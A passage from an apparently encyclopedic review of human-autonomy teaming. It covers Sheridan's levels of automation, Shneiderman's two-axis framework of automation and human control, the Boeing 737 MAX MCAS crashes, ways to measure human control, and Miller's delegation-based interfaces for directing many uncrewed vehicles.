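# High automation with high human control in human-autonomy teams

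## Automation, human control and the idea of a trade-off

Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, has long dealt with jobs in which one person directs equipment that mostly runs itself. For example, one operator might supervise a dozen uncrewed aircraft searching the sea for a missing boat. Autopilots hold each aircraft on course, software divides the search area into strips, and the operator can go minutes without touching anything. The operator is responsible for the search, but it is less clear what he or she controls. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", and reported that such jobs had spread over the preceding 15 years.

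For this operator, human control means the power to decide what a system does and to change it in time. Its four parts are authority (the right to give or refuse an order), influence on outcomes, awareness of what is going on, and the ability to intervene. An operator can have some of these without the others. For example, the operator may hold full authority over all twelve aircraft but not know that the ninth has drifted off its strip, or may see the drift but have no command that would correct it before the aircraft enters closed airspace.

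Designers long assumed that the more a machine does by itself, the less its operator controls. Some researchers now dispute this. The best-known challenge is Shneiderman's (2020) *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, which plots automation and human control on separate axes. The older assumption can be traced to a scale that two engineers wrote for undersea robots.

### Automation, autonomy and teams

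Automation is the use of a machine to carry out a function that a person could otherwise perform. In *Automation*, Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer whose ideas recur throughout this subject, defined it more favorably as everything that machines do for people faster, more accurately and more efficiently than people would do it themselves. This definition assumes that automation succeeds, so it excludes automation that made things worse, which the field spends much of its time studying.

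Machine autonomy is harder to define. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) describes automation as doing a narrow, well-defined job programmed in advance, while an autonomous machine makes decisions independently of human control, copes with some situations its designers did not foresee, and has some authority to direct its own actions. The paper adds that the distinction depends on the observer, because every machine is ultimately a deterministic algorithm. That premise is now dated, since *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) describes AI systems built on large general-purpose models as non-deterministic in their behaviour. In practice autonomy is a matter of degree, and most of the vehicles and software in this literature are partly self-directing.

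A human-autonomy team consists of at least one person and one partly self-directing machine working interdependently towards a shared goal. Interdependence is the main criterion, so a warehouse cart that plans its own routes and steers around people can be highly autonomous without being anyone's teammate. Lyons and colleagues contrast an autopilot, which a pilot sets much as one picks a floor in a lift, with an uncrewed wingman on a dangerous mission. The pilot's life depends on both machines, but with the wingman the pilot also has to know whether it will help when needed and whether they both understand the threat in the same way.

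Shneiderman rejects the idea of computers as teammates or partners and wants designers to build tools that people operate. This disagreement over the word "team" matters less for control than it may seem, because human teams also have leaders and calling a machine a teammate doesn't settle who gives the orders.

### Supervisory control

The operator with twelve aircraft exercises supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and watches while a machine runs the continuous control loop. In Sheridan's strict definition, quoted by Tsamados and colleagues, the person gives the computer subgoals and receives reports from time to time. The computer continuously reads its sensors, compares the readings with the subgoal, and moves the motors accordingly.

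Distance was one early reason for supervisory control, in which a person directs a computer that runs the fast inner control loop. Someone steering a robot arm in space by hand sees the result of each movement only after a delay, so they have to move a little, wait, look, and move again. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics*, recalled that supervisory control offered a way around the delay, and that it also helped without a delay when a remote arm had to react faster than its operator could, for instance to avoid dropping an object. Operators gave up command of individual movements but got more of the intended result, which fits poorly with the idea of a simple trade-off.

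Tsamados and colleagues list the five roles that Sheridan assigned to the supervisor, in the order in which they occur:

1. Plan, before the machine starts, what task to do and how.
2. Teach the computer the plan, by programming or instructing it.
3. Monitor the automatic action to see that it goes as planned, and detect failures.
4. Intervene, either by taking over once the machine has reached its goal or by interrupting it in an emergency and giving it a new one.
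5. Learn from experience, so as to do better next time.

In the late 1970s, an operator could teach an experimental computer-controlled arm at MIT to take a nut off a bolt by placing the gripper on the nut, recording that position with a button, and adding a half turn, a pull and a test. If the force on the arm exceeded a set limit as it pulled, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, went back and turned again. The computer repeated this cycle until the nut came free. The operator could halt everything with a stop button, or take over at once by pulling on the control stick. The computer did all of the turning, but the operator had decided what it would do and could quickly change it.

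Early thinking about automation already included one person supervising many machines. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), a history whose three phases end in 1985, traced six stages in the development of remote robots. In the first, a person does the physical task by hand. Later stages add displays, controls and computers that can close the loop for short periods, and in the last, one person supervises several processes, each with its own computer. Sheridan compared this role to supervising human subordinates. He expected planning, setting goals and teaching to eventually be the only tasks left to the person, and noted that artificial intelligence researchers were already trying to automate the planning.

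### Ten levels on one line

An older engineering approach to dividing work between people and machines was to list what each does better, as the psychologist Paul Fitts did in 1951 when writing about air traffic control. In *Automation as alien*, Sheridan considers Fitts's list well out of date because sensors and computers have since overtaken people on many of its items. Such a list also encourages the view that each function belongs entirely to either the person or the machine.

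Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) review of the remote control of undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, countered that view by proposing ten intermediate levels. Five of them show how the scale works. Suppose one of the search aircraft has detected a dark shape on the water and would have to leave its strip to look more closely.

| Level | Division of the work | The search aircraft |
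|---|---|---|
| 3 | The computer helps to find options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | Software lists four shapes and recommends the northernmost; the operator picks any of them, or none |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The aircraft keeps to its strip until the operator clicks "yes" |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | The aircraft announces the turn a minute ahead and makes it unless the operator objects |
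| 7 | The computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did | The operator learns of the turn afterwards |
| 10 | The computer does the whole job if it decides that the job needs doing, and tells the person only if it decides to | The aircraft may turn without the operator ever hearing of it |

The person's control decreases from the top of the table to the bottom. At first the person must approve the computer's actions, then can only veto them, then is only told about them afterward, and finally may not be told at all. Sheridan and Verplank's scale defines a higher level of automation partly by what the person can no longer do, so automation cannot increase along the scale without reducing human control. This trade-off follows from how they defined the levels, not from observations of operators.

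For a single decision, the trade-off is real, because an aircraft that turns without asking takes that decision away from the operator. The scale is harder to apply to a whole job. Suppose each of the twelve aircraft asks for approval once a minute and each request takes ten seconds to judge. At level 5, the operator then has 120 seconds of judging to do every 60 seconds, and must either leave half the requests waiting or approve them without looking. On the scale, this operator has more control than one at level 6 who stops only the turns that look wrong. Experiments are needed to find out whether that is also true in practice.

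The wording of the lowest level also changed. At level 1 of the 1978 scale, the person did the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to implement. A machine could therefore carry out the action even at the lowest level, and the ten levels mainly described who chose the action and who was told about it. In the version that Shneiderman reproduces from a 2000 paper, the computer at level 1 offers no assistance at all, so the scale had widened from decisions to the whole task.

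Shneiderman quotes a remark Sheridan made in 2000 that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected". Canellas and Haga (2020) report in *Unsafe At Any Level* that by 2018 Sheridan was saying he had never meant them as "a prescription for designing automation". Tsamados and colleagues collect complaints that the scale lacks empirical validation, ignores moral responsibility, and does not allow for levels that change while the system is running. A panel advising the US Department of Defense concluded in 2012 that levels of autonomy had been unproductive as a basis for planning research. Shneiderman admits that he repeated the one-dimensional picture in his own textbook.

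This idea is still most visible in automated driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automated driving into six levels from 0 to 5, and the US road safety regulator adopted them. Canellas and Haga point out that the name of every level describes what the automation can do. At level 2, the car steers and manages its speed, while the driver watches at all times, judges when the system can't handle the situation and takes over immediately when it can't. Canellas and Haga compare this driver to someone working on an assignment whose instructions only their partner has read. That person must finish the work without notice if the partner stops, and will take all the blame if it fails. The driver keeps full authority throughout but becomes less aware of the situation, and so less able to step in. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and a single number for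 the car's automation doesn't reveal it.

### Four stages instead of one job

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function can have its own level of automation, so a system is described by four values instead of the single value used in the older scale.

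No single level of automation describes the search aircraft, because some stages of its work are highly automated and others are manual. Its camera sweeps the water and stores the pictures without help, so information acquisition is highly automated. Analysis and decision-making are manual, because the operator judges which shapes in the pictures might be a boat and chooses which one to inspect. The aircraft then flies there, avoids obstacles and circles by itself, so action is highly automated too.

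If the profile is reversed, software interprets the pictures and picks the target, while a person points the camera and flies the aircraft by joystick, following directions on the screen. Counted crudely by stages, the amount of automation is the same, but the person is far busier and decides almost nothing. A person can evidently do plenty of manual work and still have very little authority, so the amount of automation is a poor guide to human control until one knows which functions the machine performs.

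Dividing automation into stages solves only part of the problem. The deciding stage still has a single scale from human to machine control, and Shneiderman complains that the refined model still treats full automation as the goal. The stages also leave out what the supervisor did beforehand. Suppose the operator has told all twelve aircraft to inspect any shape longer than five metres, but never to let more than two leave their strips at once. Each aircraft then turns without waiting for approval, which is level 7. Yet every turn follows a rule that the operator chose, in the roles that Sheridan called planning and teaching, and a scale that rates only the moment of the turn misses this control.

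### Who changes the level

The level of automation can change during a mission. In adaptable automation, the operator changes it, for example by taking manual control of one aircraft when the pictures become interesting and returning it to automated control afterwards. In adaptive automation, the system changes its own level in response to events or the operator's state. Lyons and colleagues describe a version in which sensors detect physiological signs of high or low workload, and the automation takes action once the signal crosses a preset threshold.

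Adaptive and adaptable systems can go through the same sequence of automation levels over an hour and still differ in who has authority, since only the adaptable system lets the person decide who does what. The argument for adaptive automation is that an overloaded operator has trouble noticing the overload, and that reassigning tasks adds to the workload. But adaptive automation is hard to reconcile with the principle that a person should have final authority over the automation, because it takes tasks away from the operator unasked. Some systems combine the two approaches, for example by proposing a change of level and waiting for the operator's consent.

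### What would settle the matter

The question is whether design can raise automation and human control together when one person directs many vehicles, robots or software agents, and under what conditions it fails to. Several kinds of evidence bear on this question, each with different strengths. Experiments with simulated vehicles let researchers change the automation while keeping the mission the same. How far their results apply to real work is disputed. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that existing data on human performance can support design decisions in complex workplaces, and they call the predictive value of the levels model questionable. Field trials, working fleets and accident investigations involve real consequences but seldom have a comparison group. Records of how people use software agents can show how often someone interrupted an agent, but they reveal much less about how often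 an interruption was needed.

Different aspects of human control also need different measures. A stop button shows that an operator has authority, whether or not they could press it in time. Asking an operator during a mission where the vehicles are and what they will do next tests awareness. The time an operator takes to correct a fault tests the ability to intervene. A mission score comes closest to measuring influence on outcomes, but it is also the easiest to misread, because good software can earn a high score even when the operator contributes nothing. To measure the operator's contribution, an experimenter must compare the score with what the machines would have achieved alone.

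## The argument that both can be high at once

### Two axes and four quadrants

Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, replaced the line with a two-dimensional graph. Automation increases along the horizontal axis and human control along the vertical one, so a designer can in principle raise either without lowering the other. He wants most systems for complex, poorly understood work to be in the upper right quadrant, where both are high.

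He doesn't want every system to combine high automation with high human control. He places airbags at the lower right, with high automation and low human control, because nobody has time to approve their inflation. He puts pacemakers, implanted defibrillators and defensive weapons in the same quadrant, and calls for very careful design, extensive testing and monitoring during use. Piano playing belongs at the upper left, with high human control and low automation, because the person wants to play the piece even though a machine could. Cycling, baking and playing with children are also there. The lower left, where both are low, holds simple devices such as clocks and mousetraps, and also land mines.

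He also does not want either axis at its maximum. Strips along the right and top edges of the plane mark excessive automation and excessive human control, respectively. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes, and his remedies for it limit what the operator can do. For example, a jet's thrust reversers engage only after a gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground, and a self-cleaning oven keeps its door locked above 600°F.

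Shneiderman also uses the plane to plot change over time. Cars of 1980 had modest automation and high human control. Self-driving cars of 2020 had high automation but, in his view, inadequate human control. His goal is for cars to have high levels of both by 2040. By his account, then, carmakers had been trading human control for automation, and the framework describes an alternative.

He made all of these placements by judgement, and neither axis has a unit. For example, he lists anti-lock brakes among the rapid-action devices with little human control, and later among the small automations that help drivers. The driver cannot control how the brakes pulse but keeps the grip needed to steer, so either placement is reasonable, depending on which function one considers.

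### Four designs for pain relief

Shneiderman's most detailed example is a pump that delivers pain medication to patients who are recovering from surgery, have severe cancer or are in hospice. He sketches one design for each quadrant.

| Automation | Human control | What the pump does | What the patient does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Drips a fixed amount of morphine at regular intervals | Nothing |
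| High | Low | Chooses doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors | Nothing |
| Low | High | Gives a dose on request, with a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes between doses and a limit on the total over 1 to 4 hours | Squeezes a trigger to control the dosing, within those limits |
| High | High | Uses sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose and prevent an overdose | Squeezes a trigger to ask for more, and can read why the pump limits the medicine |

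The two highly automated pumps have much the same machinery, and the main differences are a trigger and an explanation. The trigger pleases the patient, and a squeeze also gives the software information it can't otherwise get, because body sensors can't register how much pain a person feels.

It is less clear which of the two pumps with a trigger gives the patient more control. On the simpler one, the patient influences the size, frequency and total of the doses, but within tight limits. With a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes, someone who squeezes thirty times in an hour gets between six and ten doses. On the automated pump, the software picks the dose, and the patient still decides when to request one. This may give more control to a patient who mainly wants less pain, but it gives less to one who wants a particular dose.

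The design with high automation and high control also includes staff in a hospital control centre, who monitor hundreds of pumps, deal with power failures and review the records afterwards. Each patient has a little control over one pump while the staff supervise the whole fleet, so a single point on the vertical axis can't represent both. Of the two, the staff are closer to the operator of twelve search aircraft, and the sketch doesn't specify how many alarms they would have to handle at once.

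### Six interface principles

High control needs an interface that supports it. Shneiderman proposes six design rules, which he calls the Prometheus Principles, and an ordinary elevator illustrates most of them:

1. Consistent interfaces let people form, express and revise what they want. The landing has two buttons, up and down, and the car has one for each floor.
2. A continuous display shows the objects and actions of interest. In an elevator this is the number of the current floor.
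3. Actions are rapid, incremental and reversible.
4. Feedback acknowledges each action. The button lights up when someone presses it.
5. Progress indicators show how far the machine has got. The changing floor numbers tell people roughly how long they still have to wait.
6. Completion reports confirm that the job is done. A tone sounds and the door opens.

Behind these few signals, software coordinates several cars, repositions them by time of day and keeps the doors shut between floors. Triply redundant safety systems stop the car from falling.

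A phone camera illustrates reversible actions better than an elevator, since many elevators offer no way to cancel a mistaken floor. The camera continuously shows the picture the user would get, while software sets the aperture, focuses and compensates for shaking hands. Sometimes the software focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, but the user can see this before taking the picture and move the focus by touching the person on the screen.

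For the search operator, the same principles suggest a map showing every aircraft and its strip, a visible reply to each command, and a notice when an aircraft finishes. But these principles are mostly meant for one person using one device. If all twelve aircraft acknowledge every command and report every step, the operator gets twelve streams of messages and could lose track of the overall search, even if the feedback from each aircraft is good.

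### The Boeing 737 MAX

Shneiderman's main example of excessive automation is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. He objects to the system's reliance on a single sensor and to the designers' belief that it could not fail. Because of that belief, they left it out of the manual, and the pilots had no training in how to override it.

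The pilots had the means to override MCAS. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) describes how the original system worked. MCAS became active when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up, and a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. It then moved a surface on the tail, the stabiliser, to lower the nose. The pilots could stop or reverse this movement at any time with switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor still showed too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. A separate pair of cutout switches disconnected the stabiliser's motor.

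On Lion Air flight 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. In the last part of the flight, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but did not fully reverse the last few movements. A different crew had the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. Their captain used the cutout switches, and the pilots adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

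The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 apparently used the cutout switches as well, but the stabiliser was still holding the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric commands to raise the nose, which suggests the motor was connected again. MCAS activated five seconds later.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and respond at once. Its simulator tests reproduced the movement but not the faulty sensor that could cause it, so the test pilots did not face the other warnings that such a sensor sets off. In the real flights, the captain's control column shook and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. The NTSB found that the three crews each responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. The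 House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's majority staff, also blamed Boeing's lack of transparency and the aviation regulator's grossly insufficient oversight.

The label "excessive automation" fits this case imperfectly. MCAS operated only while the pilots were flying by hand and was inactive when the autopilot was on, so it ran when the aircraft as a whole was less automated. The crews mainly lacked a clear picture of what the system was doing and enough time to work it out. Boeing kept MCAS, added protections to its software, and introduced new procedures and training. If those changes work, they give pilots more control with about the same amount of automation, which supports Shneiderman's general argument more than his label.

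### Three claims that are easy to run together

The statement that high automation and high human control are compatible can mean at least three things:

1. Some systems have both.
2. The level of automation does not fix the level of control, so two equally automated systems can leave people with different amounts of it.
3. Adding automation to a particular system need not reduce the control that people have over it.

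Let *A* stand for automation, *C* for human control, and *D* for the rest of the design, including displays, overrides and training. On the one-dimensional scale, *C* falls whenever *A* rises. In the two-dimensional framework, *C* depends on both *A* and *D*, or *C* = *f*(*A*, *D*). *C* could still fall every time *A* rises and *D* stays the same. A designer who accepts the framework could therefore automate one more function, change nothing else, and find that the operator has less control.

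The elevator, the camera and the household thermostat are decent evidence that some systems have both high automation and high human control, if one accepts Shneiderman's intuitive ratings. The pain pumps and MCAS support the claim that the level of automation does not determine the level of control. Two pumps with similar dosing software offer different amounts of control if only one has a trigger, though this comparison is a thought experiment. Better warnings would have given 737 MAX pilots more control without making the plane less automated. Comparing an elevator with an airbag is weaker evidence because the two differ in task as well as in the amount of control.

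Showing that added automation need not reduce control requires comparing the same system before and after the change, which the examples seldom allow. The elevator comes closest, because automation replaced a human attendant. Riders, who now press a button instead of telling the attendant their floor, lost little or no control, while the attendant lost all of it. An operator of search aircraft resembles the rider in some ways and the attendant in others, so the result for riders doesn't show whether operators would keep control.

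### Whether control has only moved

An elevator moves the car automatically, while the rider chooses the floor. A sceptic can object that neither function is both highly automated and under high human control, so the trade-off between automation and control still holds for each.

Even if this objection is right, total automation and total human control can both be high. Suppose that automation and control add up to 1 for every function. Motion scores 1 for automation and 0 for control, and the choice of floor scores 0 and 1. To average these scores, automation should be weighted by each function's share of the work, and control by the function's importance to the rider. If moving the car is 95% of the work and choosing the floor is 90% of what matters to the rider, total automation is 0.95 and total control is 0.90. The totals would have to add up to 1 only if both averages used the same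 weights.

So even with a strict trade-off within each function, total automation and total human control can both be high, as long as most of the work lies in functions that the person doesn't much care to decide. This makes the framework less surprising, but it's still useful for deciding what to automate. It will probably fail in jobs where the laborious functions are also the ones that matter. Judging whether a dark shape on the water is a boat may be such a function.

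Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, largely accepts that control is divided in this way. He recommends setting the degree of control for each task. In driving, automation can do most of the parking, people mostly choose the route, and the driver should have full control around emergency vehicles, where a police officer may be giving hand signals. He also divides control by time. NASA's Mars rovers steer around obstacles by themselves, while controllers on the ground choose destinations and deal with broken equipment.

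Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, describe the same division as a control loop. An agent takes in the state of the world, compares it with a goal, and acts to reduce the difference. The elevator rider supplies the goal and the machine does nearly everything else. Schrills and Franke also propose a test: can the person see the system's goal and correct it? An elevator passes easily because it shows its goal as a lit number. The goal of software that weighs travel time against risk for twelve aircraft is much harder to display. Schrills and Franke present their model as a conceptual framework that still needs empirical validation.

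Relocating control can also increase it. A resident who adjusts the heating by hand can hardly keep a bedroom at a steady temperature all night. With a thermostat, the resident no longer decides when the boiler fires but gets the temperature they wanted. The operators of Sheridan's remote arms made the same exchange.

The best reply to the objection is that overrides let people change what a system does even when software does the work, including within a single function. Firefighters and furniture movers can take over an elevator, and a photographer can touch the screen to move the focus. The camera's software does all of the focusing by default, but the user can redirect it whenever it goes wrong. Automation of that one function is close to 1 and human control is well above 0, so the two add up to more than 1.

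This reply depends on the person noticing the error in time. The photographer is looking at the result and usually loses little by reacting slowly. The pilots of the 737 MAX also had an override, but for them a slow reaction could be fatal.

### Later criticism and restatements

Sadeghian and Hassenzahl (2023), in *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction*, argue that the framework relies heavily on supervisory control, which people are bad at. Supervisors get bored and tired, lose track of the situation and forget skills they no longer practise. Better displays may not solve these problems, because a machine that explained everything as it worked would overload the person watching. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl see an "inherent conflict" between giving a person control and having automation that largely controls itself. In their view, human-centred frameworks avoid the conflict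 only by limiting the automation.

Their point about monitoring is strong for cars and aircraft but weak for elevators, whose riders don't have to watch for anything. The charge that automation and human control inherently conflict goes too far, since a thermostat gives the resident control of the temperature by running the boiler automatically. But they are right that an operator who must catch a machine's rare mistakes is in a worse position than a resident choosing a setting, and most of Shneiderman's successful examples involve people choosing settings.

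The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022) of Shneiderman's later book was more favorable. The reviewer took Shneiderman's goal to be the maximum automation that still allows the highest level of human supervisory control. On this reading, control takes priority when the two conflict, which the plane alone doesn't imply. The reviewer also wished that the book had drawn more on recent human factors research.

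Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, also prioritizes control. He accepts that AI may act as a collaborator as well as a tool, which is disputed, but insists that people keep leadership and ultimate authority. This rule secures one part of control, but it does not by itself ensure that the person in charge knows when to use that authority.

Work on software agents, programs that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks of several steps, shows that whether automation and human control can both be high depends heavily on how the terms are defined. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Under that definition, more user involvement necessarily means less autonomy, much as it did on the ten-level scale. But the paper treats agency, which depends partly on the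 tools available to the agent, as a separate dimension. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that an agent with many tools that often asks its user for feedback therefore has high agency and low autonomy.

In Shneiderman's terms, that agent could well have high automation and high human control, since it does a lot of the work and its user still directs it. Part of the disagreement is therefore about definitions. Human control can rise with "automation" if the word means work that a machine carries out, but human involvement has to fall as "autonomy" rises if that means working without people. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* also reports an argument by Mitchell and colleagues (2025) that risks to people rise steadily with autonomy. Someone could accept that argument and still want agents to do more of the work under supervision.

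*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) proposes a different pair of axes for generative AI: how far people delegate decisions to the system, and how much friction they face, meaning deliberate obstacles that make them examine its output. It argues that when delegation is high, low friction leads people to accept conclusions passively, while high friction keeps them exercising judgment. This is hard to reconcile with Shneiderman's principles, which call for rapid actions and smooth interfaces. An interface can be so easy to use that people stop thinking about what they are approving. However, friction doesn't guarantee control, since a hurried user can click through any number of warnings.

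Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults with experience of AI about 45 tasks an agent might do for them, from booking travel to giving emotional support. Each person judged nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. In their written answers, people often wanted AI to carry out much of a task while they stayed involved or kept the final decision. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that delegation combines separate choices about execution, collaboration, leadership and authority.

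The survey results support this only in part. About 48% of the codable answers asked the AI to perform the task itself and 66% asked it to help or work alongside the person (an answer could do both), but fewer than 9% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. People who wanted more automation of a task also tended to want the AI to take more of a lead, which fits the older single scale from human control to automation better than it fits two independent axes. The survey also measured preferences about imagined agents, so it does not show whether people who want final authority could use it well.

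### Four things a study can measure

Shneiderman called for objective measures of control and autonomy, tied to various tasks. In a companion commentary, he expected other researchers to challenge and refine his ideas and test them with quantitative and qualitative studies. A single score for control would hide most of what went wrong on the 737 MAX.

Of the four parts of control, authority is the easiest to establish. A researcher can list the commands that the system accepts from the person and check whether anything can overrule them. Testing influence on outcomes requires an experiment in which the researcher varies the person's instructions and observes whether the result changes with them. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who disputes a diagnosis made by software. The system must let the doctor revise the diagnosis and then act on the revised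 version. Researchers can assess awareness by questioning the person during the work.

A person can intervene in time only if they can notice a problem, decide what to do and act before the harm occurs. When one person supervises many machines, the time a problem waits for attention also counts. Suppose three aircraft each need ten seconds of the operator's time and a fourth will enter closed airspace in 25 seconds. If the operator deals with the first three in order, they reach the fourth after 30 seconds, which is too late however good the display is and however quickly they then act.

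Rough ratings for some of the earlier cases show how the four can come apart.

| Person | Authority | Influence on outcomes | Awareness | Ability to intervene in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator rider | Chooses the floor, but not the speed or the route | High, since the car goes where the rider asked | Enough, from the floor display | Seldom matters |
| Phone photographer | Can override the focus and many settings | High | High, because the preview shows the result | Usually ample, less so with a moving subject |
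| Patient with the automated pump | Can ask for a dose but not set its size | Partial | Depends on the explanations | Can stop asking, but can't take back a dose |
| Pilots in the 737 MAX accidents | Could reverse the stabiliser or disconnect its motor | Brief, because MCAS acted again | Poor, with several warnings at once | Too little in the event |

Questionnaires measure how the interaction felt to the user. Schrills and Franke collect items from existing scales, such as whether an agent knew enough about the user's goals to collaborate. Feeling in control is different from being able to change the result, and experiments on people's sense of agency mainly measure the feeling.

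Shneiderman left two problems unresolved. Automation can erode the skills that people need when it fails, and people struggle to stay vigilant when they act less often. He later suggested that AI could help by alerting operators and giving them immediate feedback on their performance, but he did not report a test of the idea. Both problems can make a measurement of human control out of date. An operator who corrects a fault in eight seconds after a week of training might take far longer after a year without faults.

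### Meaningful human control

The four measures describe what a person can do, but not whether it would be fair to hold that person responsible for what the system does. Control strong enough to make that fair is called meaningful human control. Liu and Xu trace the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. It became central to United Nations debates about autonomous weapons the following year, but still has no agreed definition.

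The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made the idea more precise in 2018 by setting two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to properly understand both how it works and what is morally at stake, so that others can trace its behaviour back to that understanding.

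Engineers, designers and philosophers have since worked out four properties that a designer can check:

1. The system has an explicit domain of morally significant situations in which it ought to operate, and it stays within that domain.
2. People and machines have compatible pictures of the task, their roles and each other's limits.
3. People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
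4. Explicit links connect the machine's actions to the decisions of people who know that they are responsible.

They regard all four as necessary but not sufficient, and each as a matter of degree.

Measures of authority and timely intervention are directly relevant to whether people can act on their responsibility. The rule is that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. A manager who approves software's hiring recommendations without reading them has authority over who gets the job, but too little awareness to use it. Measures of awareness cover only half of what compatible pictures require, because they leave out the machine's picture of the person, including whether it allows for how long a tired operator takes to respond. Influence on outcomes corresponds most closely to the tracking condition, because a system that doesn't follow instructions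 can't respond to the reasons behind them.

The explicit domain and the links to human decisions are harder to assess by testing an operator, because other people settle them beforehand. On the 737 MAX, the pilots had more authority than they could use in the minutes available. By this standard, much of the responsibility belongs to the people who let one faulty sensor trigger the system and left the system out of the manual, and no measurement in the cockpit would have identified them.

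## Delegation as a way to direct many machines

An operator who cannot steer every machine can still decide beforehand what the machines will and must not do. Most designs for directing many vehicles rely on this kind of control. They are modeled on delegation, in which someone gives a subordinate a task, limits how it may be done, and keeps authority and responsibility for the outcome. The operator chooses how much detail to specify, and the machine fills in the rest.

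Early uncrewed aircraft flying over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five controllers each, often working with joysticks (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002, *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*). DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted one person to control five or more aircraft. Christopher Miller, the paper's lead author, of the research company Smart Information Flow Technologies, pointed out that people already have a way to direct several capable agents while busy with something else. A quarterback in American football, for example, does it by naming a play that the whole team knows.

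### What delegation requires

Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, lists six requirements for delegation between a supervisor and a subordinate:

1. The supervisor keeps overall responsibility for the result, and enough authority to match it.
2. The supervisor can give detailed instructions or loose ones, within the limits of what the subordinate can do.
3. The subordinate knows the work well and can do a good deal of it unaided.
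4. The supervisor knows what the subordinate can and can't do, and gives closer instructions and oversight where there is doubt.
5. The two share a language for tasks, goals and constraints. It is easy to use and suits different situations and amounts of time.
6. Each act of delegation marks out what the subordinate may decide alone. The supervisor can require it to check in before certain steps, but the more authority it has, the more work the supervisor saves.

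The list requires a capable machine and a person with authority over it, so it describes a system with high automation and high human control. The operator must still trade authority against workload, because answering requests for approval takes time. Delegation lets the operator make that trade-off separately for each task and change it later, instead of accepting one setting a designer chose for the whole system.

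Designers will probably find it hardest to guarantee that operators know their machines' limits. This knowledge comes from training and experience, but an operator who delegates a lot sees less of how the machines perform under difficult conditions.

### Five ways to give instructions

Miller distinguishes five methods of delegation, each of which gives the subordinate a different duty. He meant them as building blocks, so one order can combine several.

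| The operator gives | Example for the search aircraft | What the machine owes in return |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Find the missing boat | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
| A plan | Fly these strips from north to south | Follow the plan if possible, whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
| Something to avoid | Stay out of the closed airspace | Avoid it if possible, and report if it can't |
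| Something to include | Pass over the boat's last known position | Do it if possible, and report if it can't |
| A policy | Searching near that position is worth more than saving fuel | Work towards the best result by those values |

If the boat drifts out of the search area, an aircraft given the goal of finding it should go after it, while one given a plan should finish its strips and will have completed its task even if nobody finds the boat. A plan makes a machine easier to predict, but a goal leaves it more room to deal with surprises.

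Miller's scheme does not require software working under a policy to report failure. Software that maximises a score always has a best available option, even when every option is bad. An operator who delegates by policy therefore needs some other way to learn that the search is going badly.

Miller's main example of a policy comes from a system for sharing out bandwidth on a battlefield network. Commanders can't foresee every request for data, so they write general rules in advance. One rule might give all requests for weather information an importance of 0.2. Another might give 0.8 to weather requests from a reconnaissance task, if the data come from a particular satellite and go to a particular division. The software checks the rules in order, typically from the most specific to the most general, and the first match sets the importance. The reconnaissance request therefore scores 0.8, but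 it would have scored 0.2 if the commander had put the general rule first.

Senior commanders also have policies, and the system combines them up the chain of command. In one illustration, a junior commander's policy rates a request at 0.9 and the next commander's rates it at 0.5. The rule at that step uses the superior's value, 0.5. The commander above them rates the request at 0.7, and the rule there averages the two values, so the final importance is (0.5 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.6. The junior commander has authority to write a policy but might not realise that it has no effect on this request, since a rating of 0.1 would also lead to 0.6. Operators who adjust the weights in an automated planner also delegate by policy, so they could face a similar problem.

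### Plays

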